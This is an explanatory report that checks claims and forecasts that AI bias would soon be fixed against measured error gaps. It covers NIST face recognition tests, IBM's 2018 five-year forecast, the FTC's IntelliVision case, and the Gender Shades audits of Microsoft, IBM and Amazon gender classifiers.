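# Predictions that AI bias would soon be fixed, checked against measured error gaps

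## How a claim about error gaps can be checked

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to work out whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border officers to check travellers against their passports, and police to search for suspects. Its error rates differ by sex, age and race. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the largest public tests of the technology, calls these differences demographic differentials, and this report calls them error gaps.

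Since 2018, companies, trade groups and researchers have said that engineers had closed these gaps or soon would, in face recognition and in other kinds of AI such as speech recognition. NIST has repeatedly measured the gaps in face recognition over the same years, so many of the claims can be checked, which is rare for predictions about AI. This makes them a small test case for the larger prediction that engineers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

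### From two photos to an error rate

Face recognition software performs two tasks. In verification, or one-to-one matching, it checks whether two photos show the same person. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it compares one photo with a database of many people, such as a collection of mugshots.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's report on demographic effects, describes the steps in face recognition. A neural network converts each photo into a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes the identity of the face. The software then compares two vectors and produces a similarity score. Developers train the network on photos of known people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score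 when two photos show the same person and lower it when they show different people. After training, the system can compare photos of people who were not in the training photos.

A similarity score is not a probability. One developer's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out. To get a yes or no, the operator sets a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. Three error rates follow from that choice:

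- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of two different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that score below the threshold.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return at least one person at or above the threshold.

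Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, as a dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software showed in 2018. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80%, had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, disproportionately people of color, to mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a product with such a default and so little guidance was dangerous anyway.

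The choice of photo pairs matters as much. Two people picked at random usually differ in age, sex or race, which makes them easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a Department of Homeland Security study of one leading commercial algorithm, in which the false match rate was about a hundred times higher for pairs of the same age, sex and race than for random pairs. A vendor that tests on random pairs can therefore truthfully report a very low rate.

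Identification adds the size of the database, because each person in it is another chance of a false match. If a search amounts to N separate comparisons, each with the same independent chance of error, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and 10,000 people in the database, about 1% of searches for people who aren't in it return a match. For a group whose FMR is ten times higher, the figure is about 9.5%. This calculation assumes that the software compares the photo with each database entry separately. Some identification algorithms don't work that way, so their error rate has to be measured directly. Many police searches use no threshold, and the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever is in the photo. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 100% for every group, and the outcome depends on the person who reviews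 the list.

### Why one threshold gives two groups different error rates

Suppose the scores of different-person pairs in group A form a bell curve, and the threshold lies four standard deviations above its middle. About 3 pairs in 100,000 then falsely match. Now suppose group B's curve has the same shape but sits half a standard deviation higher, because the network is slightly worse at telling members of group B apart. At the same threshold, about 23 pairs in 100,000 falsely match, seven times as many. A shift of one full standard deviation gives about 135 in 100,000, or 43 times as many. These curves are invented, but a small shift in scores multiplies the errors whenever the threshold lies far out in the tail.

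NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the results page of its ongoing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), attributes gaps in false matches to shifted scores of this kind. It lists too few photos of a group in the training data as one possible cause, and notes that these gaps appear even with good photos. Gaps in false non-matches depend much more on how the photos are taken. Poor lighting of dark skin widens them, as does a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or very short people.

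A group can have a higher rate of one error and a lower rate of the other. If group B's same-person scores are also half a standard deviation higher, its members are falsely rejected less often than group A's. So "less accurate for group B" is ambiguous without the type of error.

Nearly all systems run on one fixed threshold. A separate threshold for each group would be an obvious remedy, but NIST explains that a system usually cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the photo. Grother and colleagues fault most academic studies on this point, because researchers often compare groups' false non-match rates at an equal false match rate. That amounts to giving each group its own threshold, which hardly any system in use does, and it hides the gap in false matches completely.

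### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap is the higher group's error rate minus the lower group's. The relative gap is the higher rate divided by the lower. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists, a system errs on 2% of male faces and 4% of female faces, and a new version lowers these rates to 1% and 2%. The absolute gap halves, from two percentage points to one, but the relative gap stays at 2. A company could truthfully say it had halved the gap, and a critic could truthfully reply that the error rate for women is still twice the rate for men.

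The two measures can also move in opposite directions, as the last row here shows.

| Change from the old version | Lower group | Higher group | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2 |
| Both rates halve | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 |
| Both rates fall by one point | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 |
| Lower rate falls to a quarter, higher rate to three eighths | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1 point | 3 |

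Whether a gap has shrunk can depend on how it is measured. *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality*, part of a World Health Organization handbook, gives the example of teenage births in Rwanda between 2015 and 2019. The difference between the poorest and richest fifths of the population shrank while the ratio grew. The handbook recommends reporting both because each carries a value judgement. The ratio emphasizes equality itself, while the difference emphasizes how much worse off the disadvantaged group is.

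The absolute gap usually matters more to the people a system affects. If one group meets an error once in a billion uses and another group twice, neither will notice. But the relative gap also matters, for two reasons. First, error rates rise steeply when photos are poor, and the Federation argues that a high ratio under good conditions may predict one at least as high under bad conditions, where the absolute numbers are no longer small. This is an inference, because nobody has a large collection of surveillance photos with known identities to test it on, but it is a reason to watch the ratio more closely in criminal investigations than in phone unlocking. The second reason is scale, since a system that errs half as often but runs three times as many searches produces more errors in total.

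The absolute gap in false match rates can also mislead because the rates are so small. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) tested two proposed fairness scores on NIST's error rates for 126 algorithms. In one example, false non-match rates ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% across groups, and false match rates from 0.001% to about 0.05%. The absolute gaps are 5.25 points and 0.05 points, so the gap in false matches looks negligible. But the highest false non-match rate is about 5 times the lowest, while the highest false match rate is about 50 times the lowest. A fairness score based on differences, where 1 is perfectly fair, put over 95% of the algorithms between 0.9 and 1.

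Ratios also have faults. A ratio is undefined when the better group has no errors, and a small group's error rate is a noisy estimate, which division makes noisier. Testers can also choose among several ratios. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 requires the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. For three groups with rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, that ratio is 2, while the worst rate divided by the best is 4. The standard also requires the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, but its value depends on how the tester draws the groups. Howard and colleagues show that error counts of 5, 5 and 10 give a coefficient of 0.25, and that merging the two groups with 5 errors each reduces it to 0. They also note that a system that rejected every pair of photos would treat all groups identically and be useless, so any gap figure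 needs the overall error rate beside it.

### Three kinds of claim

Claims that the gaps are closed or closing take three forms: "we have fixed it", "the best systems have no gap" and "it will be fixed by year X". To check any of them, an outsider needs a named system, a measure, a date, and a test run by someone other than the vendor.

A claim that bias has already been fixed should be the easiest to check, because it describes a product on sale. *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp.*, a complaint the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in December 2024, is an example of such a check. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision, a Californian company whose software was used in home security systems, advertised face recognition with "zero gender or racial bias". It had submitted its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's public results indicated that their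 error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC alleged that the company had no testing to support its claim. The settlement, as the FTC described it, forbids the company to advertise a lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". The FTC made the order final in January 2025. A settlement is not a court finding, but any customer could have checked the claim against NIST's results years earlier.

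The advertisement named a product but no measure of bias, an omission that Ferguson (2024) addressed in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He declined to define bias as unequal error rates, since the word might also refer to the developers' intentions or to the care they took. But because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, Ferguson argued, it had to support its claim under every reasonable reading, including that the rates of false positives and false negatives were equal.

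"The best systems have no gap" is a claim about the top of the field rather than one product. It can be true while most systems on sale have large gaps, so a police force can't use it to judge the software it has already bought. "No gap" may also mean only that the testers found none. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a test of n independent comparisons produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Zero false matches in 30,000 comparisons is therefore compatible with a rate of one in 10,000, which would regularly produce false leads in a large database.

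A prediction that bias will be fixed needs a date most of all, because "soon" gives no point at which to check it. It also needs a definition of "fixed", and no standard supplies one. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had ever formally specified, for any biometric application, how large a gap was tolerable. A forecaster who means a ratio below 1.5 therefore has to say so in advance.

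Outside tests matter because vendors report different error gaps. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that, in practice, the company finds error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5, far less than NIST reports. The company may be right about its own customers, but outsiders cannot check. In NIST's tests, developers submit their algorithms and NIST runs them on government photos that the public cannot obtain, which makes it hard to tune a system to the test. However, participation is voluntary, the algorithms are prototypes that may differ from the products on sale, and the photos are far better than most surveillance footage. For much of the data, NIST also has to use country of birth as a stand-in for race.

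### Scoring the forecasts

A single claim can be checked against what happened, but judging whether the people who made such claims were as confident as they should have been requires a set of forecasts. Calibration is the match between how confident forecasts are and how often they come true. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about ninety of them happen, and overconfident if only sixty do.

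Meteorologists worked on how to verify forecasts long before anyone applied such methods to technology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that they had argued over the problem for more than half a century, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The scale now known as the Brier score takes the probability given to each event, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, squares the result, and averages over all forecasts. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

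Suppose three of five forecasts that a company will close a gap by a stated year come true. A forecaster who gave all five a 90% chance scores (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 5 = 0.33, and one who gave all five 60% scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 5 = 0.24. Saying 50% every time takes no knowledge and scores 0.25, which is better than the forecaster who said 90%. Telling the cases apart also improves the score. Someone who gave 90% to the three that came true and 10% to the two that failed would score 0.01.

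Few companies attach a percentage to their claims, so the arithmetic rarely applies directly, and judging the strength of a phrase like "will soon" takes other methods. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, makes a similar distinction for weather: probability forecasts call for probability scores, while forecasts in words call for sorting into categories. The claims examined below fall into four:

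- Borne out: an independent test shows what the claim stated, by its date if it had one, on the measure it named or, if it named none, on every reasonable measure.
- Partly borne out: the claim holds for some of the systems, groups or measures it covered and fails for others, or it came true late.
- Not borne out: independent tests contradict the claim, or its date passed with the gap still open.
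- Cannot be judged: the claim is too vague for any result to contradict it, its date has not arrived, or nobody outside the company has tested the system.

Pessimistic forecasts are judged by the same standard. "These gaps will never close" also has no date, and no number of bad results can prove it, though a single system with equal error rates in a large enough test would refute it. "The gaps will still be there in 2025" can be tested, and if it is right, it deserves as much credit as a correct optimistic forecast.

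## IBM's 2018 forecast that only unbiased AI would survive

IBM made one of the few promises about AI bias that came with a deadline, March 2023. On 19 March 2018, Arvind Krishna, then head of IBM Research and later IBM's chief executive, published the company's annual "5 in 5", a list of five technologies that IBM believed would "fundamentally reshape business and society" within five years (Krishna, 2018, *Changing the Way the World Works*). The list included AI free of bias, along with quantum computers and robot microscopes for monitoring the oceans.

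### What IBM predicted

IBM staff and publicity worded the forecast in several ways, some much bolder than others. MESA's *IBM Prediction* quotes Krishna's modest version, that within five years there would be "new solutions to counter a substantial increase in the number of biased" AI systems. The slogan went further: "AI bias will explode. But only unbiased AI will survive." Shaw (2018) reported in *Robot microscopes, AI bias among IBM's 5 'life in 2023' predictions* that IBM also said it believed that bias could be tamed and that the systems able to tackle it would be the most successful.

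Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, presented the boldest version of the forecast at the company's Think conference in Las Vegas. According to Computer Weekly's *IBM Think 5 in 5* (2018), she predicted that "we will eradicate bias" within five years and that people would use only systems free of it. Computer Weekly was paraphrasing her, however. Davison (2018), who reported on the same talk, quoted her making the weaker claim that "over the next five years we can eliminate this one by one".

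The forecast contains four separate claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Biased AI systems multiply | A count of biased systems in 2018 and in 2023 |
| Tools to counter bias appear | The release of such tools by March 2023 |
| Bias is tamed, or eliminated | Independent measurements of error gaps |
| Biased products lose in the market | Sales of products with large and small gaps |

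### Whether biased systems multiplied

Nobody keeps a count of biased AI systems. The nearest substitute is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that the database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. At face value, the sharp increase came after IBM's deadline.

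But these totals cover every kind of harm, including romance scams that use deepfake videos. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur, and nearly all the reports come from English-language media. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports even if harm stays constant, while failures that have become routine stop making the news. A McKinsey survey in the AI Index also leaves the trend unclear. The share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the database's total rose by 55%. But among organizations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

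Error gaps are especially likely to go unrecorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. The losses compound, so if every filter lets through half the cases, one in 64 reaches the database; at 80%, about one in four does. Error gaps often fail at the first filter, detection. A traveller rejected by a passport gate sees only that rejection and can't tell that the gate rejects people of the same group twice as often as others. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the major databases also define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over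 time rarely appear.

A simpler argument supports IBM. In a survey that the advisory firm Gartner (2018) published a month before the forecast, 4% of chief information officers had put AI to use and another 46% planned to. If all of them did, the number of organizations using AI would grow more than twelvefold, and the number of biased systems would grow too unless the biased share fell by over 90%. IBM was therefore very probably right by 2023, and even more probably by 2026. But without a count of biased systems, the strict verdict at both dates is "cannot be judged". Anyone who expected AI to spread could also have easily made the same prediction.

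### The fairness toolkits

Tools to counter bias appeared within months. By September 2018, IBM, Google and the consulting firm Accenture had such tools, and Microsoft was planning one (Fortune, 2018). IBM also released AI Fairness 360, a free software package that became one of the best known of its kind. It includes measures of fairness for data and models, explanations of those measures, and algorithms that reduce bias (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018, *AI Fairness 360*). Its developers wanted to help companies use methods from fairness research.

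Reweighing, one of the package's algorithms, shows how such a repair works. Suppose a bank's records cover 50 men and 50 women who applied for loans, and the bank approved 30 of the men and 10 of the women. A model trained on these records would learn to favour men. Reweighing gives each past applicant a weight:

weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) / share of the group and outcome together.

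Women make up 50% of the applicants, 40% of all applicants are approved, and 10% are approved women, so each approved woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2. Each approved man gets 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3, or about 0.67. With these weights, the 10 approved women count as 20 people, and so do the 30 approved men. Weighting the rejections the same way gives both groups an approval rate of 40%. The model then trains on the weighted records.

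This removes the link between sex and approval in the training data, but it does not guarantee equal error rates afterwards. It is also hard to apply to face recognition, where the training data are photos and identities, with no approvals to rebalance.

It is hard to tell how widely companies used these tools. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, a star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy that someone can modify. When *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) appeared, AI Fairness 360 had 1,600 stars and 514 forks, while Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, had 1,200 stars and 280 forks. Mim, Vares and colleagues later counted 838 forks for AI Fairness 360 and 418 for Fairlearn in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025). Interest in both grew, but a fork doesn't show that anyone ran the tool on a product.

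Developers also stopped maintaining many other tools. Mim and colleagues collected 61 open-source fairness projects and used a statistical model to sort them by how actively developers maintained them. About 32% were active, 63% inactive and 5% archived, and 53% of projects had gone inactive within three years. Projects from companies and other organizations outside universities were the most stable.

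IBM's forecast about tools was safe because it required only that new tools exist, and it proved correct at both dates. Krishna's post mentioned that IBM researchers had already developed a method for reducing bias in training data, so the company was partly predicting the release of its own work. The forecast did not cover whether the tools worked, and Fortune noted that, as of September 2018, no outside organization had formally compared them.

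### Whether bias was tamed

By November 2019, 20 months into the five-year forecast, Rossi sounded more cautious. At a Fortune conference in Paris, someone suggested that AI Fairness 360 might encourage a "checklist mentality" in the companies that used it. Rossi replied that "there is not a moment where you check something and you're done", as Meyer (2019) reported in *IBM: The Fight Against A.I. Bias Is Never Over*. Bias could enter through every design choice as well as through the training data, and AI experts could not resolve it alone. This view is hard to reconcile with the forecast that bias would be eradicated by 2023, and it has proved much more accurate.

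The prediction that bias would be eliminated did not come true. The algorithms that IntelliVision submitted to NIST up to 2023 still had error gaps, and gaps remained in NIST's results in 2026. Rossi's phrase "one by one" does describe some products. IBM, for example, reduced the errors of its gender classifier after a critical audit in 2018, before it left general-purpose face recognition in 2020.

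"Tamed" could also mean reduced to a tolerable level, but the claim cannot be judged in that sense because no standard defines a tolerable gap. For chatbots, Stanford HAI found that the standardized data needed to track fairness over time do not exist. Almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of mathematics or programming, but few publish results on BBQ, a 2021 test of social bias. The AI Index also cites recent studies in which training that improved one property, such as privacy, worsened another, such as fairness.

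### Whether biased products lost in the market

The market can remove biased AI only if someone measures the bias, buyers see the results and care enough to act on them, and a better product is available. In August 2018, IBM scientists tried to make the results visible to buyers by proposing that developers publish a "supplier's declaration of conformity" before selling an algorithm, with its results on tests of performance, fairness and safety. An article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pursuing artificial intelligence that's free of bias* (2018) questioned whether a police department would care enough about such a document to look for a better system. The doubt is reasonable, because the police choose the software but the harm falls on the people it misidentifies.

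IntelliVision's case supports that doubt. Despite NIST's public results, the company kept advertising its software as free of bias for almost a year after IBM's deadline, and the FTC's settlement did not ban the software.

xAI's chatbot Grok, a more notorious product, also survived. In July 2025, after an update loosened its safety filters, Grok produced antisemitic statements and praised Hitler. This was hate speech rather than an error gap, but if prejudice drove AI products out of the market, Grok would have been an obvious candidate. xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. By 2026, a newer Grok had the lowest rate of invented answers among 26 models in one of the tests Stanford HAI reported.

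Taken literally, IBM's forecast that "only unbiased AI will survive" had not come true by 2023 or 2026. Testing its softer claim, that systems able to tackle bias would be the most successful, requires comparing sales with measured error gaps, and vendors seldom publish sales in that detail. Rossi repeated the idea in Fortune (2021), arguing that ethically developed AI gives companies a competitive advantage, but the article offered no sales data.

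The softer claim cannot be judged, because research on what incidents cost companies has not supplied the missing evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in their filings to the US securities regulator. When a filing left out the relevant risk, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost, and the data cannot distinguish the two.

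### Forecasts that pointed the other way

Gartner made a gloomier prediction five weeks before IBM's, in the same release as its survey of chief information officers. It predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes due to bias in data, algorithms or the teams" managing them. Many writers later misreported this as a claim that 85% of AI projects fail, as Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* describes. A project can produce some biased results and still make money for its owner.

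Gartner's actual wording is no easier to check, and its forecast cannot be judged at either date. Gartner did not define an erroneous outcome in its release or explain where the 85% came from. The true figure may be close to 100% if one biased result is enough to count, but it could be far lower if a project's results have to be wrong overall. No census of AI projects exists to compare with the forecast. The survey in which 8% of organizations reported AI incidents in 2024 and 2025 does not refute it, because that survey counted organizations rather than projects, relied on what they were willing to report and covered later years.

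In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether most AI systems in use by 2030 would employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) reports that 68% said no and 32% said yes. Some of the hopeful experts expected, much as IBM had, that markets and the law would drive out the worst systems.

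The 68% is a share of respondents, not a probability. They could answer only yes or no, so someone who was 55% sure counted the same as someone 99% sure. The figure also doesn't represent experts in general. The organizers sent more than 10,000 invitations and received 602 responses, according to the Pew Research Center's description of its method.

The deadline is still four years away, and the answer may be disputed even then. In the AI Index, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, which could support an optimistic view. But the same survey's maturity score averaged 2.3 out of 4 in 2025, meaning that most organizations were still working such practices into their operations. The question also leaves unclear whether adopting a policy counts as employing ethical principles.

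The pessimistic forecast that held up was a passing remark in Fortune (2018) that bias in AI would probably persist despite the many new tools. The remark gave no date, but it was correct in March 2023 and remains correct at the end of 2026. Like IBM's prediction of new tools, it came true partly because it was easy to fulfill, since one system with a measurable error gap would have been enough.

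## Microsoft, IBM and Amazon after the 2018 audit of gender classifiers

In February 2018, a month before IBM published its five-year forecast, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that IBM's software misidentified the sex of one in three dark-skinned women. Joy Buolamwini, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Timnit Gebru, of Microsoft Research, had tested three gender classifiers, programs that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female. The companies replied with claims about how much they had reduced their errors. Buolamwini and another colleague repeated the test that August, so, unusually, these claims can be checked against independent measurements from before and after the fix.

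Guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognizing them. A gender classifier picks one of two labels for a single photo, so random guessing would be right half the time. It doesn't compare faces, so it has no false matches. Journalists often confused the two tasks, and *Note to Press* (2019), from the US technology think tank ITIF, objected that they are as different as "apple trees and apple sauce". A smaller error gap in one task therefore doesn't prove a smaller gap in the other.

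### What the audit found

The photo sets commonly used to test facial analysis software contained few dark faces. In Adience, one of these sets, 86% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen because many of their legislators were women. A dermatologist graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. About 21% of the people were darker women, 25% darker men, 23% lighter women and 30% lighter men.

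In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested the portraits on gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold to software developers. The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
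| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall accuracy figures, which ranged from 87.9% for IBM to 93.7% for Microsoft, obscured the differences between groups. Error rates were highest for women with the darkest skin, type VI. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, two of the products misclassified about 47% of these women, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

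The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have produced the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and showed both darker and lighter people. On these, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker women and made no errors on men or lighter women. The researchers did not conclude that skin color alone caused the errors. Facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that are more common among darker-skinned people may have been rare in the training photos.

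### What IBM and Microsoft announced

The researchers sent the companies their results on 19 December 2017, seven weeks before the press reported them. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019), which repeated the test, reports that IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190.

IBM announced that when it tested the new version of its gender classifier on a similar mix of faces, the error rate for darker women had dropped to about 3.5%, "a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy", as Quartz reported in February 2018. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT that the company had been working on the new model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the audit. He said IBM had used a different neural network and half a million images with a balance of types.

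On 26 June 2018, Microsoft announced that it had reduced its gender classifier's errors by up to 20 times for men and women with darker skin and by nine times for all women. Its engineers had expanded the sets of training and test photos, collected new photos with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier.

Microsoft did not publish the remaining error rates, an omission that Perala (2018) called telling. The gap can't be calculated from a reduction factor alone, because a twentyfold reduction would bring a 40% error rate down to 2% but a 20% error rate down to 1%. Microsoft also did not say which photos it used to measure the improvement. Corbett and Vanian (2018) pointed out in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* that both companies' classifiers still did better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

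### The repeat test of August 2018

On 21 August 2018, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested two products the first audit had not covered, Amazon's Rekognition and software from Kairos, a small face recognition company. The last two columns give the gap in error rates between darker women and lighter men, in percentage points.

| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
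|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | unknown | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | unknown | 22.5 |

Microsoft's error rate for darker women fell about fourteenfold, less than the twentyfold reduction the company advertised. But the portraits included only about 270 darker women. The software misclassified about 56 of them in 2017 and 4 in 2018, and a twentyfold reduction would have left about 3, a difference of one face. For all women, the error rate fell from 10.7% to 1% or less, which is better than the ninefold reduction Microsoft claimed. The remaining gap between darker women and lighter men is just as uncertain. With 4 errors among about 270 darker women, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4%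 to 3.8%, and no errors among about 385 lighter men is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%.

IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 17%, nearly five times the 3.5% it had announced. The rate had therefore halved, whereas IBM's figure implied a tenfold drop. The figures differ because IBM counted only guesses to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%, while Buolamwini and Raji counted every guess.

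Counting only the confident guesses can make the error rate look much lower. Suppose the software classifies 100 women and is more than 99% confident about 60 of them. It gets 2 of those 60 wrong, and 15 of the other 40. The error rate is 3.3% for the confident guesses and 17% for all of them. A strict cutoff would also have removed many more of the darker-skinned women than of the lighter-skinned people from the results for IBM's 2017 version, because its confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women.

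In the repeat test, Microsoft and Megvii had removed about nine tenths of the gap on the same portraits in about half a year, which shows that the gap did not exist simply because dark skin is too hard to photograph well. All three audited companies also reduced their overall error rates, by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. IBM and Microsoft both credited more varied training photos, but neither published enough detail for outsiders to separate the effect of the data from that of the new software.

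Buolamwini and Raji argued that publicly naming companies had pushed them to act. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates when they were later tested that were similar to those of the named companies in 2017. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and their products may also have been improving. According to Puri, IBM had started work before it saw the first audit's results.

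The companies may also have improved their results on the test more than their products. Buolamwini and Gebru had not given the portraits to any company, but their paper identified the portraits' sources, and IBM built its own version of the set. A developer could tune a classifier to well-lit portraits of politicians without making it much better on other faces. Buolamwini and Raji acknowledged this possibility, and their repeat test could not rule it out because it used the same portraits. *Saving Face* (2020) introduced a second photo set, CelebSET, and discussed the ethical problems of such audits. A narrow audit draws attention to a serious fault, but it can also encourage companies to improve only on the task and for the groups that the auditors chose.

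### Amazon's objections

When the repeat results came out in January 2019, Amazon was already defending Rekognition because of the ACLU's July 2018 test on members of Congress. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU searched 25,000 arrest photos at a cost of $12.33. People of color made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, or 11 of the 28. By these figures, about 10% of the members of color were falsely matched, compared with 4% of the others, a relative gap of about 2.6.

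The ACLU's test was of face recognition, and the dispute over it was about the confidence threshold. According to POGO, a US government watchdog group, an Amazon spokesperson recommended that police use a threshold of at least 95% on the same day that an Amazon blog post recommended at least 99%. A higher threshold would have removed some of the false matches, but the ACLU's test cannot show how many, or whether the rest would still have disproportionately involved people of color.

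Matt Wood, general manager for AI at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied to the gender results in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected that the researchers had used gender classification as a proxy for face recognition, had not stated a confidence threshold, and had tested a version that Amazon replaced in November 2018. Wood was right about the version and about the difference between the tasks. But Amazon also sold gender classification, so a 31-point gap in it was a product fault whether or not it affected face recognition.

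Wood also described Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, which had found "no significant difference" in accuracy between the groups. AWS published neither the error rates nor the photos. A test of that size would have revealed a 30-point gap but could miss a smaller one. If the software misclassified 10 of 1,000 women in one group and 20 of 1,000 in another, the second group's error rate would be twice as high, but the difference would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

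For face recognition, AWS reported no false matches at the 99% threshold when it compared portraits from parliamentary websites with a million other photos. Wood did not report how many true matches the software missed at that threshold. Outsiders could not easily check the results because Rekognition runs only on Amazon's servers. Wood said it therefore could not be downloaded for testing, and offered to work with NIST on a test that would suit it.

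### Tests on other photos

*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) retested Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classifiers on the parliamentary portraits. No group had an error rate above 6.6% with Microsoft's product or 3.3% with Amazon's. Amazon's error rate for darker women had therefore fallen by roughly nine tenths since August 2018, which supports Wood's statement that the company was improving the product. Microsoft's worst result was higher than the 1.5% that Buolamwini and Raji had measured, so tests on the same portraits can give different results.

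The study also used MORPH, a much larger photo set. Microsoft's product misclassified 3.7% of the photos of Black women and 0.2% of those of white men, while Amazon's misclassified 7.1% and 0.5%. Amazon had the larger gap in percentage points, 6.6 against 3.5, but Microsoft's error rate for Black women was about 18 times its rate for white men, compared with about 14 times for Amazon.

Some of these errors may come from MORPH's records rather than the software. Of the photos of Black women that Microsoft's product apparently misclassified, 58% were also misclassified by both Amazon's classifier and an open-source one. Those photos may be unusually difficult, or the records may list the wrong sex. If all of those records were wrong, Microsoft's true error rate for Black women would be about 1.6%, still several times the rate for white men.

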